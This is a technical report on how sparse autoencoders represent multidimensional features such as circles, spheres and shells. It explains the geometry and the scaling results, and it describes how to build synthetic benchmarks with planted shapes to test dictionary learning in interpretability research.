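# Testing sparse dictionaries on planted circles, lines and other continuous features

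## Sparse dictionaries and features with more than one dimension

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry matches something a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. SAEs are a common tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what trained networks compute by examining their internal workings. Some variables are hard to represent with a single direction, such as the days of the week, which run in a cycle, and colour, which varies in hue and lightness at once. To see what a dictionary does with such variables, researchers build artificial data from circles, lines and other shapes they choose, train SAEs on it, and compare the result with what they put in.

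### Activations and superposition

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token (a word or piece of a word). The vector is a point in a space with one dimension per entry. An individual entry, or neuron, usually doesn't have a single meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) examined a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the layer they studied, and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

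A likely cause is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that spans many neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but if any two directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit can grow exponentially with d. This overlap causes interference, so a reading of one feature also picks up a little of every other feature active at the time. When features are sparse, meaning that each is active on only a small fraction of inputs, few are active together and the interference stays tolerable.

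On this view a feature is one direction plus a strength, and an activation vector x is a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is the strength of a feature on this input, which is zero for nearly all features. The task is to recover the directions and strengths from the x's alone. Many different sums give the same vector, so this is feasible only because the right sum has few terms.

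### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE attempts this in two steps. Its encoder computes one activation for each unit of the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, bₑ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The units are called latents. Papers often call them features too, but in this report a feature is a true variable in the data or the network, which a latent may or may not match. The decoder rebuilds the input as x̂ = Dz + b. Each column of D is one latent's decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation.

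Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latent activations, multiplied by λ. Without the second term, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could copy its input and reveal nothing. Ideally, the penalty would depend on the number of active latents, but that count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient for training, so the sum is used instead. The decoder directions keep a fixed length because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions. The language model stays frozen. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activation vectors from their 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents.

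SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The ReLU version uses the penalty just described, known as L1. A JumpReLU SAE sets every activation below a threshold to zero and passes larger ones through. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this brings latents close to on-off behaviour. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each input, so the experimenter sets the number of active latents in advance.

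After training, people interpret the latents one at a time. They usually either collect the inputs that activate a latent most strongly or alter the model's activations along the latent's decoder direction and observe the effect (*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, 2026). Both methods make sense only if a single latent is a sensible thing to interpret, and the same assumption is built into the architecture. In the usual designs, a latent's activation is never negative, so a latent can only add more or less of one fixed vector.

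### From directions to shapes

If a model placed the days of the week along a single direction, with Monday to Sunday as the numbers 0 to 6, Sunday would be as far from Monday as possible, even though it is the day before. A circle avoids this problem by putting day n at the point (cos 2πn/7, sin 2πn/7). Each day is then about 51 degrees from the next, and "three days later" is the same rotation from any starting day. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekday circles like this in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

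A picture of activations that has room for circles needs only a small change to the weighted sum. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call theirs an additive mixture of manifolds, a manifold being the shape that a feature's possible values trace out. Leaving out constant offsets, it reads:

x = Σ γᵢ(θᵢ)Vᵢ, summed over the few features i that are active on the input

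θᵢ is the current value of feature i, for example the angle that stands for Tuesday. The function γᵢ turns this value into coordinates on the feature's shape, and the matrix Vᵢ places the shape somewhere in activation space. A token in a sentence about a warm Tuesday might then have an activation made of a point on the weekday circle, a point on a temperature line, and a few more such points, all added together.

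The earlier sum is the special case in which every shape is a ray, which starts at zero and extends in one direction. Then θᵢ is a strength, Vᵢ is a single vector, and the term γᵢ(θᵢ)Vᵢ reduces to fᵢdᵢ. Bhalla and colleagues use the mixture as a setting for proofs, without claiming that real networks follow it. They call the word "manifold" partly a convention and partly a hope, because nobody has shown that the curved structures in real models meet the strict mathematical definition.

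The intrinsic dimension of a shape is how many numbers it takes to locate a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it.

| Shape | Coordinates of a point | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | t | 1 | 1 |
| Circle | (r cos θ, r sin θ) | 1 | 2 |
| Helix | (r cos θ, r sin θ, αθ) | 1 | 3 |
| Sphere (surface) | (r sin φ cos θ, r sin φ sin θ, r cos φ) | 2 | 3 |

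A single angle specifies a point on a circle, but the circle spans two dimensions because no straight line contains it. A point on a helix also takes only one number to specify, the distance along the curve, but the helix spans three dimensions because it climbs as it turns. The surface of a sphere spans three dimensions too, and a point on it takes two numbers to specify.

The embedding dimension sets a higher requirement for a dictionary than the intrinsic dimension does. It is the smallest number of decoder directions whose combinations can reach every point of the shape. An SAE could represent a circle with about that many latents, each used all the way round (capture), or with many latents that each fire on a short stretch (tiling). With tiling, the number of latents needed depends more on the intrinsic dimension.

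Features with more than one dimension can be stored in superposition, much as single directions can. Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis for these features as the claim that activations are sums of many sparse, low-dimensional features whose subspaces are nearly orthogonal. They prove that the number of such subspaces can grow exponentially with d, but in the arrangement they construct, the exponent shrinks with the square of the features' dimension. If no much better arrangement exists (their upper bound is too loose to rule one out), a network would benefit from storing each feature in as few dimensions as possible, because it could then represent more features.

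### When several dimensions make one feature

Points in a plane do not necessarily represent a two-dimensional feature, because any two ordinary features can be plotted together. Engels and colleagues propose a statistical test for telling these cases apart. The test takes the points that a candidate feature produces when it is active, rotates and shifts the axes in any way, and splits the coordinates into two groups, a and b. If some choice of axes makes either of two conditions true, the candidate is reducible, meaning that it breaks up into simpler features. Otherwise, it is irreducible.

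One condition is separability, which means that a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The paper's example is latitude and longitude. Every place has both, and a network may well represent them side by side, but knowing one tells you little about the other, so it is natural to count them as two features. The coordinates of real towns are only roughly independent, since land is not spread evenly over the globe. A cloud of points with a normal distribution is also separable, however stretched or tilted, because rotating the axes to line up with the cloud makes the coordinates independent.

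The other condition is that the distribution is a mixture, meaning that a definite share of the points lies in a lower-dimensional flat space where b is constant, and the remaining points lie elsewhere. Dog breeds are the example, if each breed has its own direction and every dog activates exactly one. Every dog that isn't a poodle is then at zero on the poodle axis, and the apparent many-dimensional feature is a set of one-dimensional features that never occur together.

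A circle with its points spread evenly around it meets neither condition. Its two coordinates depend on each other whichever axes one picks, because a point at the far end of one axis must have zero on the other. A straight line crosses a circle in at most two points, which is a negligible share of a continuous circle.

The seven days of the week are harder to classify than the circle they lie on. Taken literally, the mixture formula would count a perfect heptagon as reducible, because a line through any two corners contains two sevenths of the points. Real activations are noisy, and in practice Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information (a measure of how much one variable reveals about another) between a and b across all rotations. Despite the index's name, a low value means that the feature is more separable.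 The ε-mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin flat band, and a high value points to a mixture. A good candidate for a true two-dimensional feature therefore has a high separability index and a low ε-mixture index, though Engels and colleagues acknowledge that how high or low is a matter of judgement.

They also concede that the test measures only how the points are distributed, not how the network uses them. An alternative definition in their appendix is based on whether the model's answers on a given task stay the same when parts of the representation are swapped or split up. This is closer to what people who interpret networks care about, but they set it aside because it needs a chosen set of prompts and so can't be used in an open-ended search for features nobody has thought of yet.

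### Intensity

A weekday representation encodes the day, and its strength can vary with how much the text has to do with that day. Chris Olah discussed this in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), prompted by the work of Engels and colleagues. Olah argued that earlier writing on linear representations, including Anthropic's own, had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if they combine by addition and grow more intense by scaling. Most interpretability work depends on this second claim, which a circular feature can satisfy.

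Scaling restricts the geometry. Each point on the shape has to sweep out a ray as its intensity rises from zero, and a change of meaning has to be a change of angle. If a circle is centred on zero, its rays fill a disc. If it is offset from zero along a third direction, they form a cone with its tip at zero. The weekday feature in GPT-2 looks like a cone. When Engels and colleagues plotted it, the direction of greatest variation was intensity, the circle appeared in the next two directions, and its radius grew with intensity. They suggest that a cone is the better description. With intensity included, the weekday "circle" has intrinsic dimension two and embedding dimension three.

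A planted circle of fixed radius leaves out variation in distance from the centre, and this can affect the result. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found that SAEs stopped tiling the study's artificial shapes when that distance varied.

The rays also affect how one counts features. Each ray has a fixed meaning, so it looks like an ordinary one-dimensional feature for one point of the shape. A continuous shape has infinitely many such rays, and none is privileged. Olah accepts that one could probably describe any multidimensional feature by a set of one-dimensional ones, and treats the choice as partly a question of which description is more natural. Continuity would favour the single multidimensional feature. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between the two days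 have meaning, and a list of seven separate features would leave out that meaning.

### Why researchers plant the features

The idea that features can have shapes is about as old as the use of SAEs on language models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah and Josh Batson noted that a vision network could encode the orientation of a curve with two neurons, one for the sine and one for the cosine, but that an earlier study had found around ten, each responding to its own range of angles. They built a toy problem with many inputs spaced evenly round a circle, in which every data point switched on the inputs near a random angle. The small network they trained on it broke the circle up into discrete units. They described the results as extremely preliminary and suspected that some of the effect was a failure of training.

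Five months later, Bricken and colleagues returned to the idea. Their larger dictionaries kept dividing single latents into several more specific ones, a pattern they named feature splitting. They speculated that some of the underlying features might be manifolds that no finite set of one-dimensional features describes uniquely. If so, the splitting might continue indefinitely, and the "correct number of features" might not be well defined.

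There is no direct way to settle this in a real network, because its true features are unknown. A latent that fires on Tuesdays could be a complete feature or a slice of a circle, and its top examples would look much the same either way. Low reconstruction error doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since seven narrow latents can reconstruct the days as well as two broad ones. Bricken and colleagues found no single measure of a dictionary's quality that satisfied them, and they called toy models with a known ground truth "crucial to our early progress". The May 2023 update had already used such data, though only with discrete features, to investigate how many features there are. It generated sparse vectors, projected them into 32 dimensions and trained dictionaries of various sizes on the results. The curve of reconstruction error against the information needed to store the dictionary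 and its codes turned back on itself where the dictionary size matched the true number of features.

Michaud and colleagues derived a condition under which an SAE would use most of its latents to represent a few common manifolds and miss rarer features. They could not tell whether SAEs trained on real models meet this condition, because it depends on how often each true feature occurs and what shape it has, and nobody knows either of these for a language model. An experimenter who plants the features chooses both, and can check every latent against the shape it should represent.

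## Start with a single shape

The smallest planted test contains only one feature. Engels and colleagues sampled points evenly from a circle of radius 1 in the plane and trained two SAEs on them, one with 2 latents and one with 10. They trained both for 20,000 steps, using ReLU encoders and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. Because the data have no noise or interfering features, the arrangement of the latents depends only on the shape, the loss and the course of training.

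### Two latents or ten

With 2 latents, Engels and colleagues found that both had to fire on every point, and that the SAE needed its offset b to centre the reconstructed circle. Activations can't be negative, so two decoder directions reach only the points in the wedge between them. If the wedge's tip is at the centre of the circle, the wedge misses more than half of the circle. Using b to move the tip outside the circle solves this. If the two directions are at right angles and b is (−1, −1), the activations 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ are never negative and reconstruct every point exactly. This counts as capture, with as many latents as the circle has embedding dimensions.

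With 10 latents, the SAE tiled the circle: b stayed close to zero, the decoder directions spread out around the circle, and only some of the latents fired on each point. Engels and colleagues note that the directions then have "no natural/canonical choice". Rotating all ten by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged because the points fill the circle evenly. An SAE trained from a different random start can end up with its latents centred elsewhere, so a label such as "fires near 20 degrees" would describe only where one training run happened to place a latent. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such freedom could partly explain why SAE latents often differ between training runs on the same data.

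Engels and colleagues had expected tiling, because a sparsity penalty counts against a solution in which both latents are always on. In the two-latent solution above, the activations add up to 2 on average, and no other angle between the two directions gives a lower sum if the reconstruction is exact. Ten evenly spaced directions can reconstruct the same circle with activations that add up to about 1.03.

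Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4, 8 and 24 latents, again with ReLU encoders and an L1 penalty, and marked the arc on which each latent fired. As they added latents, the arcs became shorter and the loss fell slightly. The loss levelled off only after they had added dozens of latents.

### The cost of n latents

Suppose n decoder directions of length one point out from the centre at equal angles, 2π/n apart. A point on the circle lies between two neighbouring directions, and a weighted sum of those two can rebuild it exactly. If the point is at angle φ from one neighbour, the weights are sin(2π/n − φ)/sin(2π/n) and sin φ/sin(2π/n), and they add up to

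cos(φ − π/n) / cos(π/n)

The sum is 1 when the point lies on a decoder direction, and it is largest halfway between two adjacent ones. Its average over the circle is tan(π/n)/(π/n).

If a dictionary's directions have unit length, the activations that rebuild a point at distance 1 from the centre must add up to at least 1, because the steps from the centre to the point can't total less than the straight-line distance. For a point between two neighbouring decoder directions, the activations add up to more than 1, but the excess shrinks as those directions move closer together.

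A different rule allows only the nearest latent to fire. A single latent can't rebuild most points exactly, and the best reconstruction is the point's projection onto that latent's direction. The squared error is sin² of the angle between the point and that direction, which averages 1/2 − sin(2π/n)/(4π/n).

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Mean L1 cost, exact reconstruction from two neighbours | Mean squared error, nearest latent only |
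|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 45° | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 36° | 1.034 | 0.032 |
| 24 | 15° | 1.006 | 0.006 |

Extra latents help under both rules, but by less and less. For large n, the squared error and the amount by which the L1 norm exceeds 1 are both close to 3.3/n², so doubling the number of latents removes about three quarters of each. At λ = 0.1, going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the penalty term from 0.127 to 0.105. Going from 8 to 24 lowers it only to 0.101, and adding any number beyond that lowers it by less than 0.001. This fits the levelling off that Michaud and colleagues saw after dozens of latents.

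These figures assume ideal codes, in which the best activations are worked out separately for every point. A trained encoder computes activations with one matrix multiplication and a simple cut-off, so it may not reach this ideal. With 24 latents, the ideal activation of a latent falls almost in a straight line, from 1 at its own direction to 0 at its neighbour's. A ReLU latent's activation follows a cosine minus a constant, which falls slowly at first. If it matches the ideal at both ends, it is about 0.75 at the halfway point, where the ideal is about 0.5, and the combined output of the two neighbours overshoots the circle's radius by almost half. A trained ReLU SAE therefore has to depart from the ideal code, for example with wider arcs and more overlap. The nearest-latent figures are easier to reach, because a TopK SAE with k = 1 produces exactly those activations if its encoder and decoder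 use the same directions.

The gain from extra latents does not depend on even spacing or on two dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version for spheres of fixed radius. They start with a dictionary that spans the sphere's subspace, with one direction per dimension and codes that may be negative. (An ordinary SAE needs two latents per dimension for this, one for each sign.) Under an L1 penalty, the best codes are slightly too small, because shrinking them a little lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction loss. Their loss halves the squared error, so each coordinate falls short by λ wherever all the codes are active.

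On a circle, the leftover error then has horizontal and vertical components of size λ, so it points along a diagonal and has length λ√2. If the dictionary has an extra decoder direction along that diagonal, each small unit of activation on it lowers the reconstruction term by λ√2 and adds only λ to the penalty, so the total loss falls. Dalili and Mahdavi show that the same holds for any extra direction in the subspace that isn't already a basis direction or its opposite, as long as λ is less than the radius divided by √d, where d is the dimension of the subspace. The original directions can already represent every point, so the extra direction only allows representations with a smaller L1 norm.

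The proof concerns ideal codes, so it gives the lowest loss that any encoder could reach with a given decoder. It does not show whether training finds such a solution, and the experimental results on spheres are mixed.

### Spheres of fixed radius

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on single spheres of radius 1 in spaces of various dimensions, with λ = 0.1. Each run took 12,000 steps with 2,048 points per step. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. They summarised the curves with a power law in which the loss is proportional to n^(−β), where n is the number of latents, and measured β between 100 and 10,000 latents. For dimensions 6 to 8, β was roughly 0.05, so going from 100 to 10,000 latents lowers the loss by only about a fifth.

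The ideal L1 penalties help to explain why the curves are so long and shallow. A dictionary with two latents per dimension, pointing in opposite directions along each axis, has a mean L1 penalty of 1.27 on a circle, 1.5 on an ordinary sphere and 2.33 on a sphere in eight dimensions. The lowest possible penalty is 1 in every case, so adding latents can reduce it much more in eight dimensions than in two, but this takes far more latents. On a circle, doubling the number of latents halves the gap between neighbours. The surface of a sphere in eight dimensions is seven-dimensional, so halving the gap there takes 2⁷ = 128 times as many.

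### When the radius varies

All these shapes have a fixed radius, but the radius of the weekday circle in GPT-2 grows with the feature's intensity. Michaud and colleagues therefore ran the same test on thick shells, with points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the centre. The long curves disappeared, and the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, which would be four for a flat ring. They think the SAE probably learns a basis for the subspace, with one latent for the positive side of each axis and one for the negative side. They found the same plateau with JumpReLU SAEs, which they trained with a different sparsity penalty.

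They call this probably the strongest argument against their own worry that a few common shapes use up the latents of real SAEs. It is their most important result for anyone generalizing from the unit circle, because a modest change to the data turned tiling into something close to capture. They leave open what happens when a curve "ripples", meaning it has few intrinsic dimensions but winds through many dimensions of the space, which none of their spheres or shells does.

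They don't explain the plateau in detail, and it looks odd given the arithmetic for ideal codes. The L1 penalty for rebuilding a point at distance 2 is exactly twice the penalty for a point at distance 1 in the same direction. Going from 4 latents to 8 therefore lowers the penalty by the same proportion at every radius, and Dalili and Mahdavi's result applies to each radius in the shell separately. With ideal codes, the loss would keep falling, so the plateau must come from the encoder or the training.

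A likely reason is that a fixed threshold can't pick out the same narrow arc at every radius. This is an inference from the geometry, and Michaud and colleagues didn't test it. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when the projection of the input onto its encoder direction exceeds a threshold, so the boundary of the region where it fires is a straight line in the plane. If 24 latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each fires up to 15 degrees on either side of its direction, the threshold is cos 15°, or 0.966. At distance 0.5 from the center, the projection is at most 0.5, so no latent fires. At distance 2, each latent fires up to 61 degrees on either side, so every point activates about eight latents instead of two.

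The activation sizes are also wrong. A ReLU latent outputs the amount by which the projection exceeds the threshold. Along the latent's own direction, this excess is 0.034 at distance 1 and 1.034 at distance 2, so the activation grows thirtyfold when it should double. JumpReLU avoids this error because it outputs the whole projection once it exceeds the threshold, but it still activates too many latents at large radii and none at small ones.

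A latent is active over the same angles at every radius only if its threshold is zero, and it is then active over half the circle. With zero thresholds, adding latents beyond four doesn't help. Suppose n latents point in evenly spaced directions, where n is even and at least four, and each latent's activation is 4/n times the point's projection onto its direction when that is positive, and zero otherwise. The latents then reconstruct every point exactly, at every radius. Their activations add up to 4/π, or 1.273, times the radius on average, which is the same for 8 or 24 latents as for the four-latent basis. The same calculation in d dimensions gives a flat loss from 2d latents onwards, which is where Michaud and colleagues saw their curves level off.

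This doesn't prove that zero thresholds are the best an encoder can do on a shell. Some mixture of thresholds might give a small gain that training didn't find. To separate the two explanations, one could keep the shell data but replace the encoder with a procedure that solves for the best activations on each input. If the encoder is the obstacle, the loss should start falling again beyond two latents per dimension.

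### A selection rule that ignores scale

TopK has no fixed threshold, so whether a latent fires depends on how its activation ranks against those of the other latents. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the region of input space where a latent can fire under each design. For ReLU and JumpReLU, it is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For TopK, it is a union of "hyperpyramids", which widen with distance from the centre and so separate inputs by angle. Bhalla and colleagues saw a similar contrast when they mapped which latent was strongest in different parts of a language model's weekday space. The borders were angular for TopK SAEs and straight for L1 SAEs.

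Tiling a shell requires a narrow arc that keeps its angle at every radius, so the plateau may not carry over to TopK. If the encoder has no offset, doubling the input doubles every activation and leaves their ranking unchanged. The reconstruction also doubles, and the squared error quadruples. For a noiseless shape centred on zero whose radius varies independently of direction, the average loss is therefore the loss at radius 1 multiplied by the average squared radius. The shell and the thin sphere then have the same best dictionary, and their loss curves have the same form.

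On this account, whether TopK benefits from more latents depends on k, the maximum number that may fire at once. With k = 1 on a circle, the error keeps falling as the number of latents grows, as in the last column of the table. With k = 2, the four-latent basis already rebuilds every point exactly, so adding latents cannot reduce the error. More generally, a basis is enough for a feature that spans d dimensions when k is at least d. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when k is less than d, the number of decoder directions needed to keep the error below ε grows at least as fast as (t/ε)^((d−k)/k), where t is the radius. For a circle with k = 1, the exponent is 1, so halving the permitted error at least doubles this lower bound.

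Their experiments only partly match this picture. In one, they placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space with 5% noise and trained an SAE with 256 latents on each. TopK kept four latents active, which is more than any of the three shapes needs. They report that the latents still divided each shape into local regions, as the latents of a ReLU SAE did. Part of this evidence is weak, because they coloured each point by the decoder direction most closely aligned with it, and any dictionary with many different directions would produce patches of colour. Their tuning curves for the circle and the helix are better evidence because they show activations confined to part of the shape.

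With TopK, once k is large enough, a basis and many kinds of tiling can fit the clean shape equally well. The reconstruction loss then favors neither, and the outcome may depend on where the 256 directions start. Some training recipes, including Bhalla and colleagues', also add a term that makes unused latents active again, which works against a solution that uses only four latents. Dalili and Mahdavi warn that their L1 analysis doesn't show that TopK training must split a feature.

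In another experiment, the same researchers did find something close to a basis. They built 768-dimensional inputs, each the sum of four features from a set of 256. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They then counted how many of a TopK SAE's 4,096 latents supplied 90% of the activity within each feature's subspace.

| Active latents allowed per input | 1 dimension | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 12 dimensions | 16 dimensions |
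|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

With 64 active latents, the counts stay close to two latents per dimension, which is also where the ReLU and JumpReLU curves levelled off on shells. With 32, each of the four features gets only eight active latents on average. The 16-dimensional features then spread over hundreds of latents, and the share of their variance that the SAE explained fell from 92.6% to 47.1%. This spread fits the idea that TopK splits up a feature when too few latents can fire at once. However, the 12-dimensional features stayed compact, even though eight latents would have been too few for them as well. A TopK SAE can divide its active latents unequally, so the average of eight is only a rough guide.

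These experiments varied the number of dimensions and the number of active latents, but not the spread of the radius. A direct test would be to train TopK SAEs on Michaud and colleagues' thin spheres and thick shells, first with k below d and then with k equal to d. If the scaling argument is right, the form of the curve should depend strongly on k and not on the thickness of the shell. Bhalla and colleagues' synthetic data come close to part of this comparison, because they include both circles of fixed radius and flat disks, on which the radius varies, and all the SAEs trained on them use TopK. But every input is a sum of several shapes, so the effect of the radius is mixed with interference from the other features.

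## Build data with many planted shapes

In a real network, several features are active at once and interfere with one another, and they compete for a limited number of latents. A test on one isolated circle leaves out both effects, so studying either requires data with many planted shapes. Bhalla and colleagues built such a benchmark and described it in enough detail for others to copy it.

### The recipe

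The benchmark has eight types of shape: segments, circles, flat disks, spheres, helices, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips (bands with a half twist) and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral). Each type comes in six variants with different radii, lengths, widths or pitches, which makes 48 planted features. Four of the types need new formulas:

| Shape | Coordinates of a point | Intrinsic dimension | Embedding dimension |
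|---|---|---|---|
| Flat disk | (r cos θ, r sin θ), with r varying | 2 | 2 |
| Swiss roll | (θ cos θ, h, θ sin θ) | 2 | 3 |
| Möbius strip | ((1 + t cos φ/2) cos φ, (1 + t cos φ/2) sin φ, t sin φ/2) | 2 | 3 |
| Torus (doughnut) | ((R + r cos φ) cos θ, (R + r cos φ) sin θ, r sin φ) | 2 | 3 |

Bhalla and colleagues then place each shape in a 128-dimensional activation space. For a shape with embedding dimension k, they fill a 128 × k matrix with random normal numbers and apply a QR decomposition, which turns the columns into k perpendicular unit vectors. These vectors serve as the shape's axes. The shape keeps its exact form, and different shapes end up at random angles to each other.

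To make a sample, they pick four of the 48 features at random, pick a random point on each, and add up the four vectors. They then add normal noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ per coordinate, which comes to less than a ten-thousandth of a typical sample's length. They keep the noise this small so that reconstruction quality depends on how the SAE organises the shapes rather than how well it removes noise. The training set has two million samples and the evaluation set one million. For every evaluation sample, they store which features were active and what each one contributed, so they can score the SAE feature by feature.

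On this data they train TopK SAEs with 512 latents, one for each of nine values of k from 3 to 25. The eight types have 21 embedding dimensions in total, or 2.6 on average, so the four active features in a typical sample take up 10.5 dimensions. An SAE that used a basis for every shape would need about that many active latents, and the values of k range from well below that number to well above it.

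### Giving every shape the same size

Before placing a shape, Bhalla and colleagues shift its mean to zero and divide it by its root-mean-square size, which they estimate from 50,000 points. Without this step, the largest Swiss roll would reach about 14 units from its axis, while the smallest circle has a radius of 0.5, so a point at the roll's edge would have about 800 times the squared length of a point on the circle. An SAE trained on squared error would use its latents for the rolls and could treat the small circles as noise.

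Circles, spheres, disks and segments each come in six variants that differ only in size, so rescaling makes the six variants of each shape identical. Half of the 48 features are therefore repeats of these four shapes in different random positions. They are useful as replications, but they don't test whether size matters.

Shapes of equal total size also differ in how much variance they have in each dimension. A segment has all its variance in one dimension, whereas a sphere has a third in each of three, so a latent that covers one dimension of a segment removes more error than one that covers one dimension of a sphere. Variance can also be very uneven within a shape. The helices make three turns with a radius of 1 and climb 0.1 to 0.6 units per radian. About 23% of the variance lies along the axis in the flattest helix and about 91% in the steepest, so a dictionary could score well on the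 steepest by treating it as a straight line.

A centred segment extends equally far on both sides of zero, so unlike a ray, it needs two latents, one for each half. Centring also removes any offset like the one that makes the weekday feature in GPT-2 look like a cone. Without an offset, a circle has no fixed direction that shows the feature is active whatever its value.

### Positions and intensities

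Bhalla and colleagues spread the points evenly over each shape. Choosing coordinates uniformly does not always do this. If the distance of a point from the centre of a disk were uniform between zero and the radius, half of the points would fall in the inner quarter of the area, so they use the square root of a uniform random number to set the distance. Similarly, points on a sphere bunch together at the poles if both angles are uniform.

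Points on real features are unlikely to be spread so evenly. Text probably mentions recent years more often than distant ones, and the names of the days give seven clusters on a circle with little in between. Uneven density could favour tiling. If only the nearest latent can fire, seven latents leave a mean squared error of 0.065 on an evenly filled circle of radius 1, but almost none on seven tight clusters, because each cluster can have its own latent. Bhalla and colleagues did not vary the density of points, so we can't tell from their data how strong this effect is in a trained SAE.

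The benchmark also fixes intensity, so an active circle always has the same radius. Intensity can be varied by multiplying a feature's contribution by a random positive number in each sample. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) do this in *SynthSAEBench*, a much larger benchmark with 16,384 planted features that are all single directions. When they increased the spread of intensities, the decoder directions of every type of SAE they tested matched the planted directions better, but the latents became worse at detecting whether a feature was active. Their explanation is that a wide spread makes a direction stand out more, but also makes the weakest activations hard to distinguish from interference. Varying the intensity matters more for curved features, since a varying radius stopped ReLU SAEs from tiling isolated spheres.

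### Frequencies

Every feature in Bhalla and colleagues' data is active in one sample out of twelve. Real features vary widely in frequency, and this alone can change what an SAE finds, even if all the features are straight. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active per sample, and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions when all were equally frequent, and 43% when their frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%.

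Three other designs did far worse: JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which limits the number of active latents across a batch instead of in each input) and Matryoshka (in which the first latents must also reconstruct the input without the rest). They recovered almost no features when frequencies were equal and 7–9% when they were skewed, nearly all of them among the most frequent. They still explained about 71% of the variance in the skewed data, in part because the most frequent tenth of the features accounts for more than 60% of all activity in such a distribution.

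Skewed frequencies are also needed to test the concern of Michaud and colleagues that common shapes take latents away from rare features, because no feature is rare when all are equally frequent. The benchmark's SAEs also have more latents than a basis for all 48 shapes requires. At two latents per embedding dimension, that basis takes 252 of the 512 available. A test of competition would need a long tail of rare features and a dictionary too small to give every shape as many latents as it could use.

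### Which features are active together

Bhalla and colleagues choose the active features without regard to what they represent. The choices aren't quite independent, because exactly four features are active every time, so the presence of one makes each of the others slightly less likely (a correlation of −1/47). A fixed number also suits TopK, which uses a fixed number of latents. If each feature were switched on independently with probability 1/12, the average would still be four, but the number would often be as low as two or as high as six.

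Features in real text are correlated because related subjects come up together. To control this correlation in synthetic data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw one normally distributed number per feature for each sample, with chosen correlations between the numbers. They then switch on the features whose numbers exceed a threshold. The threshold sets how often a feature is active, so one can change the correlations without changing that frequency. In their tests, stronger correlation raised the explained variance but made latents slightly less accurate at detecting features. This fits earlier findings that SAEs merge correlated features into one latent.

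Their software can also make features mutually exclusive, so that at most one of a group is active at a time. Such groups would be a useful control for curved shapes. If an SAE shatters a circle, the resulting latents exclude one another, as do the latents for dog breeds that each have their own direction. Planting both kinds of feature would test whether a method for finding shapes can tell them apart.

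The positions of two features can also depend on each other. Features for month and temperature might often be active together, and a July sentence would also tend to have a high temperature. Correlating only which features are active leaves out this dependence between values. Such dependence is harder to interpret because, under the definition of Engels and colleagues, two features whose values depend on each other start to look like one higher-dimensional feature.

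### Lines, curves and shapes that come apart

Straight features belong in the data as a control. SAEs are designed for such features, so if an SAE recovers the lines but splits the circles, the shape is a plausible cause. If it fails on both, something else is wrong, such as the sparsity setting or the length of training. SAEs often fall short even on straight features. On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data, which contain only straight features, the best SAE reached an F1 score (a measure of detection accuracy with a maximum of 1) of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. Bhalla and colleagues' control group is small, since only six of their 48 features are lines.

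Some of the planted shapes arguably aren't single features. If the experimenter draws a Swiss roll's height h and angle θ independently, the roll separates into a flat spiral and a line by the separability test of Engels and colleagues. A Clifford torus, a torus in four-dimensional space made of two circles at right angles, also separates into its two circles if their angles are independent. A dictionary that represented these parts separately would be right by that test, but a score based on 48 whole shapes would count the shapes as split. An experimenter can avoid the problem by leaving these shapes out, making their coordinates dependent, or deciding in advance to accept either answer.

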